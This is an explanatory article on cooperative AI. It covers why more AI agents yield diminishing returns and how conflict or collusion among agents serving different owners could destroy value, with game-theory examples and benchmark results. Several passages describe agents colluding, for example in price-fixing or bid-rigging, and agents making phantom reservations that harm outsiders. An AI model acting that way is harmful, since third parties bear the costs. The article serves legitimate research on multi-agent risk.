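# Coordination among humans and AI systems, and the risk of conflict between machines

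## What the claim says, and the notions it rests on

An AI agent is an AI system that pursues a task over many steps by taking actions, such as running code or sending messages. It acts on behalf of a principal, the person or organisation that set the task. Several agents whose actions affect one another make up a multi-agent system, even if no one meant them to interact. Cooperative AI is the field that studies how such agents, and the people around them, can act so that all parties do better than they would by acting alone or against each other.

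Much of the work in this field bears on a two-part claim. The first part is that adding more capable AI agents does not by itself speed up progress, because the agents and the people around them must also cooperate effectively. The second is that conflict between machines could destroy value on a catastrophic scale, even if each machine does what its owner wants. The two parts rest on different premises, and one can accept either and reject the other.

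### More agents, more progress?

The first part answers a hopeful forecast. *The Novelty Bottleneck* (2026), a paper on how much human effort AI-assisted work still needs, cites two versions of it. Leopold Aschenbrenner envisions hundreds of millions of AI agents that compress a decade of research into a year. Dario Amodei, the head of the AI company Anthropic, describes a "country of geniuses in a data center" that does a century's worth of biology in a decade. Against this, the argument runs:

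1. Developers can copy a trained system for the price of the computing power each copy uses, so the number of capable agents can grow very fast.
2. Large projects consist of parts that depend on one another, so a group's output depends on how well its members fit their work together as well as on how good each member is.
3. Skill at fitting work together does not come automatically with skill at the work.

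So extra agents speed up progress only as far as they, and the people who direct them, can cooperate.

Hardly anyone disputes the first premise, which is also the main reason to expect many agents rather than a few. Training a leading model is expensive, but the developer pays only once. Hammond, Chan and colleagues (2025), in *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI*, point out that this cost is spread over what may be millions of running copies. The supply of human experts is fixed by comparison. Hammond and colleagues also argue that firms will deploy agents that act and adapt on their own, because these have a commercial advantage over systems that wait for a person. They add that the more agents firms deploy, the more often those agents will meet.

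*Organizing Intelligence* (Imas, Koh and Legg, 2026) draws a distinction that is useful for the second premise. It separates competence, which raises an organisation's output at any given size, from coordination, which governs how output changes as the organisation grows. In the paper's model, better coders and writers make every firm more productive but do not change which size of firm is most productive. Only better coordination makes it worthwhile to add members.

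The third premise is where the argument could fail, though current evidence mostly supports it. In the experiments of *More Capable, Less Cooperative?* (2026), more capable language models sometimes cooperated less than weaker ones, even though they lost nothing by helping. *CooperBench* (2026) reports that cooperating coding agents did much worse than a single agent with the same total workload. Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026) concludes from its own series of trials that coordination does not naturally emerge from greater intelligence. But these findings are about particular systems, and there is a decent case that the premise will stop being true. Hammond and colleagues think it reasonable to expect agents with a common goal to coordinate better as their general abilities improve. Imas and colleagues note that copies of one model share the same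 internal representations and can hand over their complete working state, whereas a human colleague hands over a summary. They treat whether AI will escape the human limits on coordination as an empirical question, which seems right. The first part of the claim is therefore safest as a statement about present systems and those built like them.

Trivedi, Jaques and colleagues (2026) argue for a stronger version of the claim in *Solipsistic Superintelligence is Unlikely to be Cooperative*. They hold that in a world of many humans and many AIs, cooperation is "a necessary condition for sustained beneficial outcomes". They use "cooperation" broadly, for the process by which a society settles on good arrangements and avoids bad ones, which can include competition. Theirs is a position paper that supports the claim with argument and with examples from other people's research.

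### Conflict without disobedience

The second part needs more premises:

1. Different people and organisations will deploy agents, and the goals of those agents will partly conflict.
2. Such agents can arrive at an outcome that every principal likes less than some other outcome open to them, although each agent serves its own principal faithfully.
3. The more powerful the agents, the more such an outcome can cost.
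4. Greater intelligence does not reliably prevent it.

The ease of copying AI systems supports this argument less than it supported the earlier one. A million copies with one owner and one goal satisfy the first premise of the earlier argument but not of this one, because what matters here is the number of principals. Clifton (2020), in *Cooperation, Conflict, and Transformative Artificial Intelligence*, grants that a single dominant actor would at first sight make conflict less likely, at least once its dominance was secure.

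Trivedi and colleagues illustrate the first two premises with a mild example, set in San Francisco on an imagined Friday evening in 2027. Three competing reservation systems make phantom bookings to keep tables free for their users. The restaurants' own systems respond by overbooking, and pricing algorithms react to demand that does not exist. Hundreds of people cannot dine while tables stand empty in fully booked restaurants, even though no system has malfunctioned or disobeyed its instructions.

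Center on Long-Term Risk's *Coordination challenges for preventing AI conflict* uses the Cuban Missile Crisis of 1962 to illustrate the catastrophic version. Both governments would have regarded total nuclear war as a moral catastrophe, so in a broad sense both shared humanity's values, yet they still came to the brink of it. The article argues that a superintelligent Kennedy and a superintelligent Khrushchev might have fared no better. The analogy shows that an outcome can be possible even when both sides dread it. It is weaker evidence of how likely that outcome is, since the two governments eventually stepped back.

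### Three games

Game theory, the mathematics of decisions whose results depend on what others decide, makes these premises precise. A game consists of players, the actions open to each, and a payoff for each player in every possible outcome. A payoff is a number measuring how much the player values that outcome. An equilibrium is a set of strategies, one per player, in which no player can gain by changing only its own strategy. A Pareto improvement is a change that makes at least one player better off and none worse off, and an outcome is on the Pareto frontier if no such change is possible. In the tables below, one player picks a row and the other a column, and the row player's payoff comes first.

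The simplest case is a pure coordination game. Two cars approach each other on an unmarked road, and the payoffs (chosen here for simplicity) are 1 for passing safely and 0 for a collision.

| | Keep left | Keep right |
|---|---|---|
| **Keep left** | 1, 1 | 0, 0 |
| **Keep right** | 0, 0 | 1, 1 |

There are two stable solutions, one where both drivers go left and one where both go right, and neither driver minds which. Their only difficulty is picking the same one. Driving skill doesn't help with that, but a single message does. If one driver announces "left", she has no reason to lie, and the other has no reason not to go left too.

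Without the message, coordination can fail. Hammond and colleagues trained one copy of GPT-3.5, an older OpenAI model, on American driving rules, under which drivers pull over to the right for an emergency vehicle, and another on Indian rules, under which they pull over to the left. The two then had to clear a path together. Copies without this training failed in 2 of 40 simulations, while the specialised pair failed in 31 of 40. The experiment shows that two agents with the same aim can fail because each has learned its own job well. It doesn't measure how often such clashes will occur, because the researchers built the clash into the experiment.

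The prisoner's dilemma is harder because the players care which outcome they reach. The numbers are Clifton's, and the labels fit an arms race, which scholars of international politics often use the game to describe.

| | Disarm | Arm |
|---|---|---|
| **Disarm** | −1, −1 | −3, 0 |
| **Arm** | 0, −3 | −2, −2 |

If the other side disarms, arming yields 0 and disarming yields −1. If the other side arms, arming yields −2 and disarming yields −3. Arming is better in either case, so both sides arm and get −2, although each would get −1 if both disarmed. Mutual arming is the only equilibrium, and mutual disarmament would be a Pareto improvement on it. A message does not help much, since each side would like the other to believe its promise to disarm even if it plans to arm. A game of this kind, in which each party's best choice leaves all of them worse off than joint restraint would, is called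 a social dilemma.

The dilemma can remain even if the agents care almost entirely about the common good, as an example by Conitzer and Oesterheld (2023) in *Foundations of Cooperative AI* shows. Two agents each supply half of a service and choose a quality from 0 to 7. The service is only as good as its worse half, and each agent's payoff is the quality of the service plus a small bonus: 4 for the agent that chose the lower quality, or 2 each if they chose the same. If both choose 7, both get 9. An agent that drops to 6 gets 6 plus 4, which is 10. The other then does better at 5 than at 7, and the reasoning repeats until both choose 0 and get 2 each. A bonus of 4 is not very small on a scale of 7, but the same unravelling happens on a scale from 0 to 700, where the bonus is well under one per cent of the range. The example assumes that the agents play once and reason only about their own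 payoffs. Repeated interaction can sustain cooperation, but not every conflict is repeated; Conitzer and Oesterheld give the example of nuclear war.

In chicken, two drivers head straight at each other and each would like the other to swerve. The payoffs are again Clifton's.

| | Swerve | Drive on |
|---|---|---|
| **Swerve** | 0, 0 | −1, 1 |
| **Drive on** | 1, −1 | −10, −10 |

If the other driver will swerve, it pays to drive on, and if the other will drive on, it pays to swerve. So there are two equilibria in which one driver yields, and each driver prefers a different one. Intelligence does not settle which of them should give way, and this is the core of the argument that Center on Long-Term Risk makes for the fourth premise. (The same article allows that advanced systems might reason their way to a shared standard of fairness. It doubts only that anyone can count on it.)

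In a third equilibrium, both drivers choose at random. Each is indifferent between swerving and driving on when the other drives on in one meeting out of ten, so they crash in one out of a hundred. If the crash is ten times worse, −100 instead of −10, each drives on in only one meeting out of a hundred, and they crash in one out of ten thousand. The average loss from crashes falls from 0.1 to 0.01 per driver. This complicates the third premise. Clifton writes that losses from failed bargains may grow massively with the capabilities of the parties, and the loss from any one crash certainly does. But players who understand the danger also become more careful, so the expected loss need not rise. The argument for catastrophe therefore has to include some way for caution to fail. Clifton suggests that it could fail because a driver can win by visibly throwing out the steering wheel, and if both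 do so at the same moment, neither can swerve.

### Miscoordination, conflict and collusion

Hammond and colleagues define miscoordination as the failure of agents with the same goal to cooperate, as when the two cars collide on the unmarked road. They define conflict as the failure of agents with different goals to cooperate. Conflict covers any outcome that falls short of the Pareto frontier, including mutual arming, the crash in chicken, lawsuits, overfished lakes and wars.

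This use of "conflict" is wider than the everyday one, and in one respect narrower. If one side disarms and the other arms, the payoffs are −3 and 0. The first side does very badly, but any outcome that was better for it would be worse for the second side, so by this definition there is no conflict. The definition covers waste but not unfairness, so a world in which every agent gave in to the strongest could be free of conflict in this sense.

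Agents collude when they cooperate in ways that outsiders have reason not to want. The prisoner's dilemma can also describe two shops, with "disarm" meaning keeping prices high and "arm" meaning undercutting. The cell with −1 for each player then represents price-fixing. The payoffs stay the same because the table never included the customers. Whether cooperation is good depends on how it affects those outside the game, and harmful cooperation is a danger in its own right.

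In one hard case for the three terms, two rival construction firms each give an AI agent the same instruction, "win the bridge contract", and both agents are copies of one model. They bid each other down until the winner makes a loss. This price war is a conflict rather than miscoordination, even though the instructions are identical, because each agent puts its own firm's victory first. Hammond and colleagues would call the agents' goals symmetric, as when two agents want the same prize and only one can have it. Identical goals would require both agents to rank every outcome in the same order. Conitzer and Oesterheld expect this situation to become common, since different people may well use copies of the same software to act for them.

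Whether a failure is miscoordination or conflict depends on how the agents rank the outcomes, and who owns them matters only if it affects that ranking. Two self-driving cars from rival manufacturers have nearly identical goals on a narrow road, because a collision would harm both far more than either could gain by cutting in. If they collide, they have miscoordinated. Agents with a single principal can be in conflict if their instructions are incompatible, as Anthropic found when it told three copies of a model to rewrite the same program, each in a different language. If the two bidders agreed to keep their prices high and take turns winning, they would be colluding at the expense of whoever pays for the bridge.

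Distinguishing miscoordination from conflict matters because the remedies differ. Agents that miscoordinate need a convention or a way to communicate, while agents in conflict may already have both and use the communication channel to bluff. Problems can arise even when agents fully share a goal. *Aligning AI Teams* (Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues, 2026) found that teams working towards one goal often built less safe software than a single agent running on the same model.

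### How the field took shape

Computer scientists have simulated groups of interacting programs since the 1970s, and in the 1990s they began designing such groups for auctions, negotiation and disaster response. Much of this work assumed that the programs shared a goal. In 1997 Sarit Kraus argued for also studying agents with mixed motives.

The Center on Long-Term Risk published Clifton's research agenda in January 2020, though later papers often date it to 2019. The agenda introduced the possibility of catastrophe. Clifton drew on political science research into why rational states go to war when a settlement would leave both better off, and asked what would change if the parties were machines that could make credible commitments, modify themselves and model one another.

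*Open Problems in Cooperative AI* (Dafoe, Hughes and colleagues, 2020) gave the field its name and a much wider scope, from merging traffic to pandemic preparedness, including cooperation among humans with the help of AI. Dafoe and colleagues grouped the abilities needed for cooperation into four kinds: understanding others, communicating with them, making commitments, and building institutions such as norms and laws. They also warned that some of these abilities are equally useful for coercion. GovAI, the research centre that Dafoe first directed, says in a summary of the same title that the paper led to the creation of the $15 million Cooperative AI Foundation.

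That foundation published the 2025 report by Hammond and colleagues, with Clifton among the co-authors. The report catalogues the ways groups of agents go wrong, whereas the earlier agendas had asked which abilities agents need to cooperate. It places collusion alongside the two failures of cooperation and lists seven conditions that make all three more likely, including private information, networks that spread errors, and the difficulty of making believable promises. It draws on real events and new experiments where possible. By its own account, it leaves out almost all the benefits of multi-agent systems, so it does not estimate whether the risks outweigh them.

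## Why more agents do not bring proportionally more progress

A group of a hundred rarely does a hundred times the work of one member, so buying computers to run more agents may not be enough to compress a decade of research into a year. Engineers, economists and statisticians described four reasons for this long before anyone built an AI agent, and each has a short formula.

### Steps that cannot be split

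In 1967 the computer architect Gene Amdahl pointed out that extra processors speed up only those parts of a program that can run side by side. The same goes for agents. Let f be the share of a job that n agents can do in parallel. The rest has to happen in sequence however many agents there are, so the job goes faster by a factor of

1 / ((1 − f) + f/n)

Suppose a job takes one agent 100 hours, and agents can share 90 of those hours of work, so f = 0.9. Ten agents finish the shared work in 9 hours, but the other 10 hours remain, so the job takes 19 hours, a speed-up of 5.3. A hundred agents need 10.9 hours, a speed-up of 9.2. No number of agents can finish in less than 10 hours, so the speed-up never exceeds 10.

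The tenth of the work that cannot be divided among agents varies by job. It may consist of waiting for a cell culture to grow or for a particular person to make a decision. Amdahl's law covers only the time needed to finish a single job. Agents that cannot speed up one project can start others, which may raise total output unless all the projects end up waiting for the same person or laboratory.

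### Communication

Frederick Brooks, who managed the development of a large IBM operating system in the 1960s, explained in *The Mythical Man-Month* why adding programmers to a late project can make it later. A group of n members contains n(n − 1)/2 pairs, and each pair may need to coordinate. Growing from ten members to eighty multiplies the number of people by eight and the number of pairs by about seventy, from 45 to 3,160.

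The loss from coordination depends on how much time each link takes. Suppose that dealing with each colleague takes up 1 per cent of a member's time. In a group of ten, each member loses 9 per cent of their time, and the group does the work of 9.1 undisturbed members. In a group of eighty, each loses 79 per cent, and the group does the work of 16.8. Output peaks at 25.5 when the group has about fifty members, so the last thirty to join reduce its total output.

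Organisations avoid this by limiting who talks to whom. Wu, Liang and Hu (2026), in *When the Mythical Man-Month Meets Agentic Web Systems*, apply Brooks's argument to AI agents and note that with a central coordinator, the number of links grows only in proportion to the number of agents. If one of eighty agents coordinates the rest, there are 79 links. But all 79 run through the coordinator, and its reading and deciding can become a step that the other agents cannot share.

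Wu and colleagues also had teams of 1 to 32 agents build eight web applications, and counted the tokens, or word fragments, that the agents read and wrote. As teams grew, tokens per agent fell until there were about eight agents and then rose, while the total rose throughout. This doesn't show that eight is the best team size, because token counts reflect how much a team costs to run rather than how fast or how well it works, and an agent with less to do also uses fewer tokens.

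### Duplicated research

Researchers who work at the same time often try the same things. The economist Charles Jones allowed for this in a 1995 model of economic growth, which Ord (2026), in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, applies to AI research. With one letter changed, its central equation is

dA/dt = δ · L^λ · A^(1 − b)

Here A is the level of technology, dA/dt is the pace at which it improves, L is the number of researchers and δ is how productive each of them is. The exponent b, which is positive, reflects that new ideas get harder to find. The exponent λ covers duplication and poor coordination, and it is at most 1. If λ is 1, ten times as many researchers make progress ten times as fast. If λ is 0.5, they count as only 3.2 times as many, because 10^0.5 ≈ 3.2, and a hundred times as many count as ten. (The 0.5 is an illustration, not a measurement.)

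Duplication matters even more once AI systems do the research that improves AI systems. In the version that Ord discusses, A stands for the efficiency of AI, and the research workforce L is the available computing power multiplied by A. Substituting this into the equation raises A to the power 1 + λ − b. With computing power held constant, progress is faster than exponential only if λ is larger than b, so the benefit of a growing workforce has to outweigh the growing difficulty of finding ideas. If b were 0.6, growth would be faster than exponential with a λ of 0.8 but slower than exponential with a λ of 0.5. In this model, the amount of duplicated work can therefore determine whether an intelligence explosion happens.

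Ord adds a condition that the standard equation leaves out. Progress cannot approach infinity within a finite time unless the time from one AI system to its improved successor shrinks towards zero. This resembles Amdahl's point. If each round of improvement includes a training run that takes weeks, a larger workforce cannot make the round shorter than those weeks.

### Correlated errors

When agents vote or check one another's work, they help only so far as they make different mistakes. Let r be the correlation between the errors of any two agents, with 0 for independent errors and 1 for identical ones. The average of n such answers varies 1 + (n − 1)r times as much as the average of n independent ones. The group is therefore worth only

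n / (1 + (n − 1)r)

independent agents. At r = 0.2, ten agents are worth 3.6 and a hundred are worth 4.8. The number never exceeds 1/r, which is 5.

Correlation between agents makes a majority vote much less accurate. *The Ringelmann Effect in Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (Bertalanič and Fortuna, 2026) uses an approximation that works for any number of voters. By this approximation, if each agent is right 60 per cent of the time, a majority of a hundred independent agents is right about 98 per cent of the time. At a correlation of r = 0.2, that falls to about 67 per cent, which is not much better than asking one agent.

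This limit applies to judgement, not to the division of labour. Ten agents translating ten chapters still do ten chapters' worth of work, even if they all misread the same idiom.

### A scaling law for AI teams

Bertalanič and Fortuna measured how the effective number changes as teams of language models grow. They named the pattern after Maximilien Ringelmann, a French agricultural engineer who reported in 1913 that people pulling together on a rope each pull less than they do alone. Their law for a team of N agents is

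R(N) = 1 / (1 + c(N − 1)N^(−β))

where R is the effective number divided by N. This is the formula for correlated errors with c·N^(−β) in place of the fixed correlation r, so the correlation may fall as the team grows. The parameter c sets how much the agents duplicate one another, and β sets how fast the duplication fades with team size. If β is 0, the team can never be worth more than 1/c agents. If β lies between 0 and 1, the effective number keeps growing, though more slowly than the team. Only if β is 1 or more does it grow in proportion.

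Researchers can estimate the two parameters by running teams of two, three and five agents on a set of questions and measuring how varied their answers are. The measure is 2^H, where H is the entropy of the answers in bits. It equals 1 if all agents agree and N if they all differ; a team of five that splits four to one scores 1.65. Dividing by N gives R for each team size, and c and β are the values that bring the curve closest to these points. Bertalanič and Fortuna did this with a small open model, Qwen2.5-7B, and then predicted the results for teams of seven to thirty. Their predictions were off by 5.5 per cent on average, compared with 32 and 73 per cent for two rival formulas.

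In the main experiments, each agent answered alone and then revised its answer twice. In the debate condition it saw the other agents' answers before revising, and in the self-correction condition it saw only its own. On arithmetic word problems, thirty self-correcting agents produced as much variety as about six independent ones, while thirty debating agents produced only as much as 1.8. Debate therefore removed most of the variety that a larger team might have added. Accuracy rose by a similar amount in both conditions, from about 10 per cent to between 26 and 28 per cent, which suggests that the improvement came from revising rather than from seeing other agents' answers.

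For debating teams, β was close to 0 on all three sets of questions, so the ceiling is 1/c. The table gives c, with the ceiling in brackets.

| Debating team | Exam questions | Arithmetic problems | Graduate science |
|---|---|---|---|
| Copies of a model with 7 billion parameters | 0.85 (1.2) | 0.57 (1.8) | 0.81 (1.2) |
| Copies of a model with 32 billion parameters | 0.96 (1.0) | 0.77 (1.3) | 0.97 (1.0) |
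| Three small models from different developers | 0.54 (1.9) | 0.35 (2.9) | 0.56 (1.8) |

These numbers look worse than they are, because a team in which every agent gives the right answer also has an effective size of 1. Larger models probably agree more in part because they are right more often. Variety is not always useful either, since thirty agents giving thirty different wrong answers would have an effective size of 30. Bertalanič and Fortuna also measured whether the agents were right or wrong together, instead of how varied their answers were. By that measure, even the self-correcting teams reached a fixed ceiling on arithmetic.

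The law supports a fairly narrow conclusion, that putting the same question to more copies of a model soon stops adding information. The work is a preprint, most of its models are small by current standards, and its questions have short answers. The work doesn't cover teams that divide a project among themselves.

### Workplaces where people remain one of the steps

Software companies are a good place to study these limits, because developers use AI heavily and their tools record each step of the work. A developer saves a set of changes as a commit and submits finished work as a pull request. A colleague reviews it before it is added to the product, and the company eventually sends users the changes in a release.

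He, Agarwal and colleagues (2026), in *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review*, followed 802 developers at one software company from January 2024 to April 2026. In June 2025 the company's chief technology officer set the goal of doubling merged pull requests per engineer within a year, and the company put no cap on spending for AI tools. By April 2026 the average active developer was submitting 2.09 times as many pull requests as in early 2025. Some of that rise may have other causes. When He and colleagues compared developers only with colleagues in the same month, they estimated that AI multiplied output by 1.46. (Two methods that use only colleagues who had not yet adopted AI as the comparison gave average gains of 14 and 18 per cent, neither of them significant at the usual 5 per cent level. He and colleagues argue that these methods understate an effect that grows with use.)

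Meanwhile the number of pull requests had grown by a factor of 3.1 and the number of reviewers by only 1.5, so each reviewer faced about twice the load. The company coped mostly by automating review, which in Amdahl's terms reduced the part of the work that had to wait for people. The share of pull requests reviewed by a person fell from 89 to 68 per cent, and the share with a written comment from a person fell from about 39 to 21 per cent. The share with automated review rose from about 19 to 84 per cent.

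It is unclear whether the company's code quality suffered as a result. Developers did not undo a larger share of changes than before, and AI-written changes did not lead to an unusual number of follow-up fixes. But He and colleagues warn that such measures miss many defects and are a poor guide to how hard the code will be to maintain. They also regard the company as an unusually favourable case, so its gains are better read as an upper bound than as typical.

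In *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026) studied many more developers, over 100,000 users of the code-sharing platform GitHub, and followed the work into later stages. They matched each user who adopted an AI tool with a similarly active user from a year earlier. The table shows how much each kind of output grew after developers had adopted all three generations of tools: autocompletion, agents that work alongside the developer, and agents that work alone.

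| Output | Multiple of the earlier level |
|---|---|
| Lines of code | 17.3 |
| Commits | 2.8 |
| Pull requests | 2.5 |
| Projects worked on | 1.5 |
| Releases | 1.3 |

The gain shrinks at every stage. Demirer and colleagues attribute this to the people at the later stages, and they express the strength of the bottleneck as an elasticity of substitution of 0.25 between AI output and human effort. An elasticity of 0 would mean that the two are like left and right shoes, where more of one is useless without more of the other. With X for AI output, H for human effort and equal weights (chosen here for simplicity), an elasticity of 0.25 gives

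output = (½X^(−3) + ½H^(−3))^(−1/3)

If human effort and AI output both start at 1 and human effort stays there, doubling AI output raises the result by 21 per cent, and unlimited AI output raises it by only 26 per cent. Amdahl's law has the same form with −1 in place of each exponent, which corresponds to an elasticity of 0.5. Under that law, with the same weights, unlimited AI output would double the result, so the estimate implies an even tighter bottleneck.

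We can only infer from the pattern that people cause the shrinkage, and other things could contribute. AI tools may write longer code for the same job, and a release can contain many improvements or few. Demirer and colleagues also looked at four app marketplaces. New apps became more common in three of them, but in none did new apps as a group get more use or interest, judging by ratings and downloads in the first three months. The extra apps may be poor, or users may need time to find them. The data don't show which explanation is right, though in the second case users' attention would be one more human step.

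The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code* reports that Anthropic has found human code review to be the new constraint as its model Claude writes more of the company's code. Anthropic calls this an example of Amdahl's law. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) examines public code from 224 organisations that work on AI. People reviewed about 80 per cent of the pull requests that showed no trace of AI, and the rate was typically 8 percentage points lower for those that did. The gap disappears when contributors are weighted, which suggests that a few very active contributors account for it.

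According to The Decoder's *Anthropic says Claude now writes over 90% of its code*, Anthropic describes a future in which people still set the direction while 100 of them do the work of 10,000 or even 100,000. By Amdahl's law, a hundredfold gain is possible only if the steps left to people make up at most 1 per cent of the original work, and a thousandfold gain only if they make up at most 0.1 per cent. Setting direction might fit within those limits, but reviewing a large share of the code would not.

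Earlier research examined the more basic question of whether a person and an AI system do better together than apart. In 2024 Michelle Vaccaro, Abdullah Almaatouq and Thomas Malone pooled 106 experiments in *When combinations of humans and AI are useful*. On average, the combination did better than people alone but worse than the better of the two alone. It tended to do better than the person alone when the person was the stronger partner, but worse than the AI alone when the AI was stronger. The experiments predate today's agents, so the averages are mainly of historical interest.

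Later studies have mostly compared people with AI to people without it, and their results vary widely. He and colleagues cite a trial with early-2025 tools in which experienced open-source developers became 19 per cent slower, and a study of 16,223 Microsoft engineers who produced roughly 40 per cent more pull requests in the weeks when they used AI most. *Who is using AI to code?* (Daniotti, Wachs and colleagues, 2026) estimates that AI writes 29 per cent of new Python functions in the United States and that it raised quarterly code output by 3.6 per cent. None of these results show whether the AI would have done better without the person, which a company needs to know before it removes a human step.

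### Can copies of one model escape the limits?

All four limits come from experience with people or ordinary computers, and AI agents differ from both. Copies of one model start with the same knowledge, work quickly, and may be able to take over the steps that people now perform. Genewein, Franklin and colleagues (2026) calculate in *From AGI to ASI*, a Google DeepMind report, that if effective computing power keeps growing tenfold a year, developers could in ten years run ten billion copies for each one they run today. They accept that tasks which still need a person may become bottlenecks, but add that this would increase the pressure to automate those tasks.

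The objection is strongest against the communication limit because, as Imas and colleagues noted, copies can pass on their complete working state. If each link takes up 0.1 per cent of an agent's time instead of 1 per cent, the group in the earlier illustration still stops gaining from new members, but only once it has about five hundred instead of fifty.

When agents take over human steps, the steps that cannot be split also limit the speed-up less. In the earlier example of a 100-hour job, 10 hours could not be split. Suppose 8 of those hours are human review and 2 are a test that has to run its course. If agents do the review ten times as fast, it takes 0.8 hours. Ten agents then finish the job in 11.8 hours instead of 19, and the highest possible speed-up rises from 10 times to about 36 times. The test now takes up 2 of the 2.8 hours that cannot be split, and faster agents cannot shorten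 it.

AI agents might duplicate one another's research either less or more than human researchers do. Agents that share a complete record of what has been tried can avoid repeating it, and a coordinator can assign each of them a different direction, which is often impossible for people in rival laboratories. But copies with the same training and the same record will tend to have the same next idea, and telling them to differ does not guarantee that they will find an idea none of them would otherwise have had.

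The change that relieved the first limit also makes correlated errors worse. Suppose a writer makes a mistake in 10 per cent of changes and a reviewer would miss 10 per cent of mistakes. If the two fail independently, 1 per cent of changes go through with a mistake. If the reviewer is a copy of the writer and their failures correlate at 0.8 (again an illustrative figure), 8.2 per cent of changes go through with a mistake, and the review catches less than a fifth of the mistakes. The company that He and colleagues studied made this kind of substitution when it moved review to machines, although it is unknown how closely its automated reviewers' errors matched those of its AI writers.

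Better models do not clearly solve this. They make fewer mistakes, which may matter more than anything else, but in Bertalanič and Fortuna's experiments the outputs of the larger model's copies also agreed more. Mixing models from different developers was the only change that raised the ceiling, though never as far as three. Mixing also makes communication harder, because models with different internal representations cannot transfer their working state directly and have to exchange explanations, much as people do.

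## How AI teams with one shared goal perform

The limits described so far apply to any group, but the formulas do not show how much performance real teams of AI agents lose. Researchers measure the loss by giving the same task to a team and to a lone agent, whose result is called the single-agent baseline. Because the agents in a team share a goal, their failures to work together are miscoordination.

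A fair comparison also needs equal computing budgets. Three agents using three times as many tokens in total as one agent ought to do better even if they never cooperate, because the single agent could have used the extra tokens to check its work or try again. Among the main experiments, only Kim, Gu and colleagues (2025), in *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems*, tried to equalise budgets, and they seem to have only partly succeeded. In the others, the teams generally had larger budgets, which exaggerates the teams' gains and makes the cases where they did worse stronger evidence against them.

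### One agent against four kinds of team

Kim and colleagues compared a lone agent with four team structures. In an independent team, three agents work separately and a program strings their answers together without comparing them. In a centralised team, a coordinator divides the task among three agents and combines their findings. In a decentralised team, three agents debate for three rounds. A hybrid team has a coordinator, and its members can also message one another. They tested all five arrangements with nine models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic on six sets of tasks, a total of 260 combinations (one model was no longer available for the last two sets).

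The table gives the average success rate of a lone agent and the relative change with two of the team structures.

| Task | One agent | Centralised team | Independent team |
|---|---|---|---|
| Financial analysis | 35% | +81% | +57% |
| Web research | 32% | 0% | −35% |
| Office tasks | 63% | −1% | −11% |
| Repairing software | 52% | −3% | −15% |
| Command-line tasks | 34% | −19% | +2% |
| Crafting items in Minecraft | 57% | −50% | −70% |

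On average, teams did about as well as lone agents (−0.3 per cent), but results varied widely by task. The largest gain was 80.8 per cent in financial analysis, where success rose from 34.9 to 63.1 per cent, and the largest loss was 70.0 per cent in Minecraft, where success fell from 56.8 to 17.0 per cent. Decentralised teams did best on web research (+9.2 per cent) and office tasks (+5.6 per cent). The figures for software and command-line work are rough, since each combination faced only 20 tasks.

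Financial analysis suits a team because agents can work on its parts separately. One agent read regulatory news, another searched company filings, a third looked at the effects on operations, and the coordinator combined their findings. A lone agent went through the same sources one after another and covered less. In Minecraft, a lone agent can craft a wall in three steps: look up the recipe, place the blocks and craft. The centralised team assigned the recipe, the inventory and the crafting to separate agents, and used up its budget on messages about the first two jobs, which hardly needed doing.

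Kim and colleagues also report that teams tend to lose once a lone agent succeeds on more than about 45 per cent of tasks. Little room for improvement is left by then, but the burden of coordination remains. The rule held for 94 per cent of the combinations of model and task set in software and command-line work, but the statistical support for it is weaker than the paper suggests. In the simple version of the analysis, a link this strong between the lone agent's success rate and the effect of adding agents would turn up by chance 0.4 per cent of the time. That figure rose to 10.5 per cent when the researchers allowed for similarities among results from the same set of tasks. The stricter test still supported a much less interesting result, that teams do better on tasks that lone agents also find easier. The exact threshold depends on a coefficient that is not statistically distinguishable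 from zero. The rule also has exceptions, since decentralised teams gained on office tasks where lone agents succeeded 63 per cent of the time, and centralised teams lost on command-line tasks where lone agents succeeded 34 per cent of the time. It seems best to treat 45 per cent as a rule of thumb.

The same caution applies to the paper's general formula for predicting team performance, which explains about 37 per cent of the variation in results held back for testing (R² = 0.373). A simpler formula that uses only the ability of the underlying model, the number of tools and the number of agents explains 36 per cent, so detailed measurements of coordination, such as how many messages the agents send, added almost nothing. The full formula does better at the easier problem of choosing a team structure. It correctly predicts the best one in 87 per cent of held-out cases, compared with 54 per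 cent for a formula based on ability alone. But when Kim and colleagues applied it to three newer models, it wrongly predicted that the hybrid structure would be best for all three.

### How errors spread, and what the teams cost

An error can spread through a team if one agent builds on another's mistake. Kim and colleagues report that independent teams amplified errors 17.2 times and centralised teams only 4.4 times. These figures are estimates, taken from the agents' logs, of the extra work that coordination failures cause, not of the increase in failed tasks. Independent teams failed on 63 per cent of tasks and lone agents on 53 per cent, so the teams failed about 1.2 times as often. Once the analysis accounted for other features of the teams, error amplification by itself no longer helped to explain how well they did.

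There is still good reason to think that checking helps. In 16 to 25 per cent of cases, depending on the tasks, lone agents left out a fact they had already established. The rate was 8 per cent in teams with a coordinator that compared the agents' findings, and 24 per cent in independent teams, which made no such comparison. But more checking is not always better. Hybrid teams had the most channels for catching mistakes, but their agents misunderstood messages or got in each other's way in 12 per cent of cases, compared with 2 per cent for centralised teams.

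The paper describes the budgets as equal, at about 4,800 tokens per trial, but its other figures suggest that teams used more tokens than lone agents. Lone agents took 7.2 turns on average, centralised teams 27.7 and hybrid teams 44.3. Lone agents also solved about three times as many tasks per thousand tokens as centralised teams, although their success rates were nearly the same, which is hard to reconcile with equal token use. If the teams did use more tokens, the extra computing explains part of their gain in financial analysis, and their losses in Minecraft would probably have been worse on an equal budget.

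Turns also rose faster than team size. The curve that Kim and colleagues fitted is

turns = 2.72 × (n + 0.5)^1.724

where n is the number of agents. It predicts about 69 turns for six agents and 157 for ten. On a fixed budget, each agent in such a team would have very little left for its own thinking. The main experiments used at most four agents, however, so the prediction for ten is an extrapolation.

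### Coding partners who cannot see each other's work

A coordinator hides some of the difficulty of working together, because the members need to understand only their own assignments. The experiments in *CooperBench* had no coordinator. In each of the 652 tasks, two agents add one feature each to the same open-source program. The features are compatible but involve overlapping parts of the code. Each agent works on its own copy and cannot see its partner's, but it can send messages at any time. Software then merges the two sets of changes, and the pair succeeds only if both features work. In the baseline, one agent builds both features.

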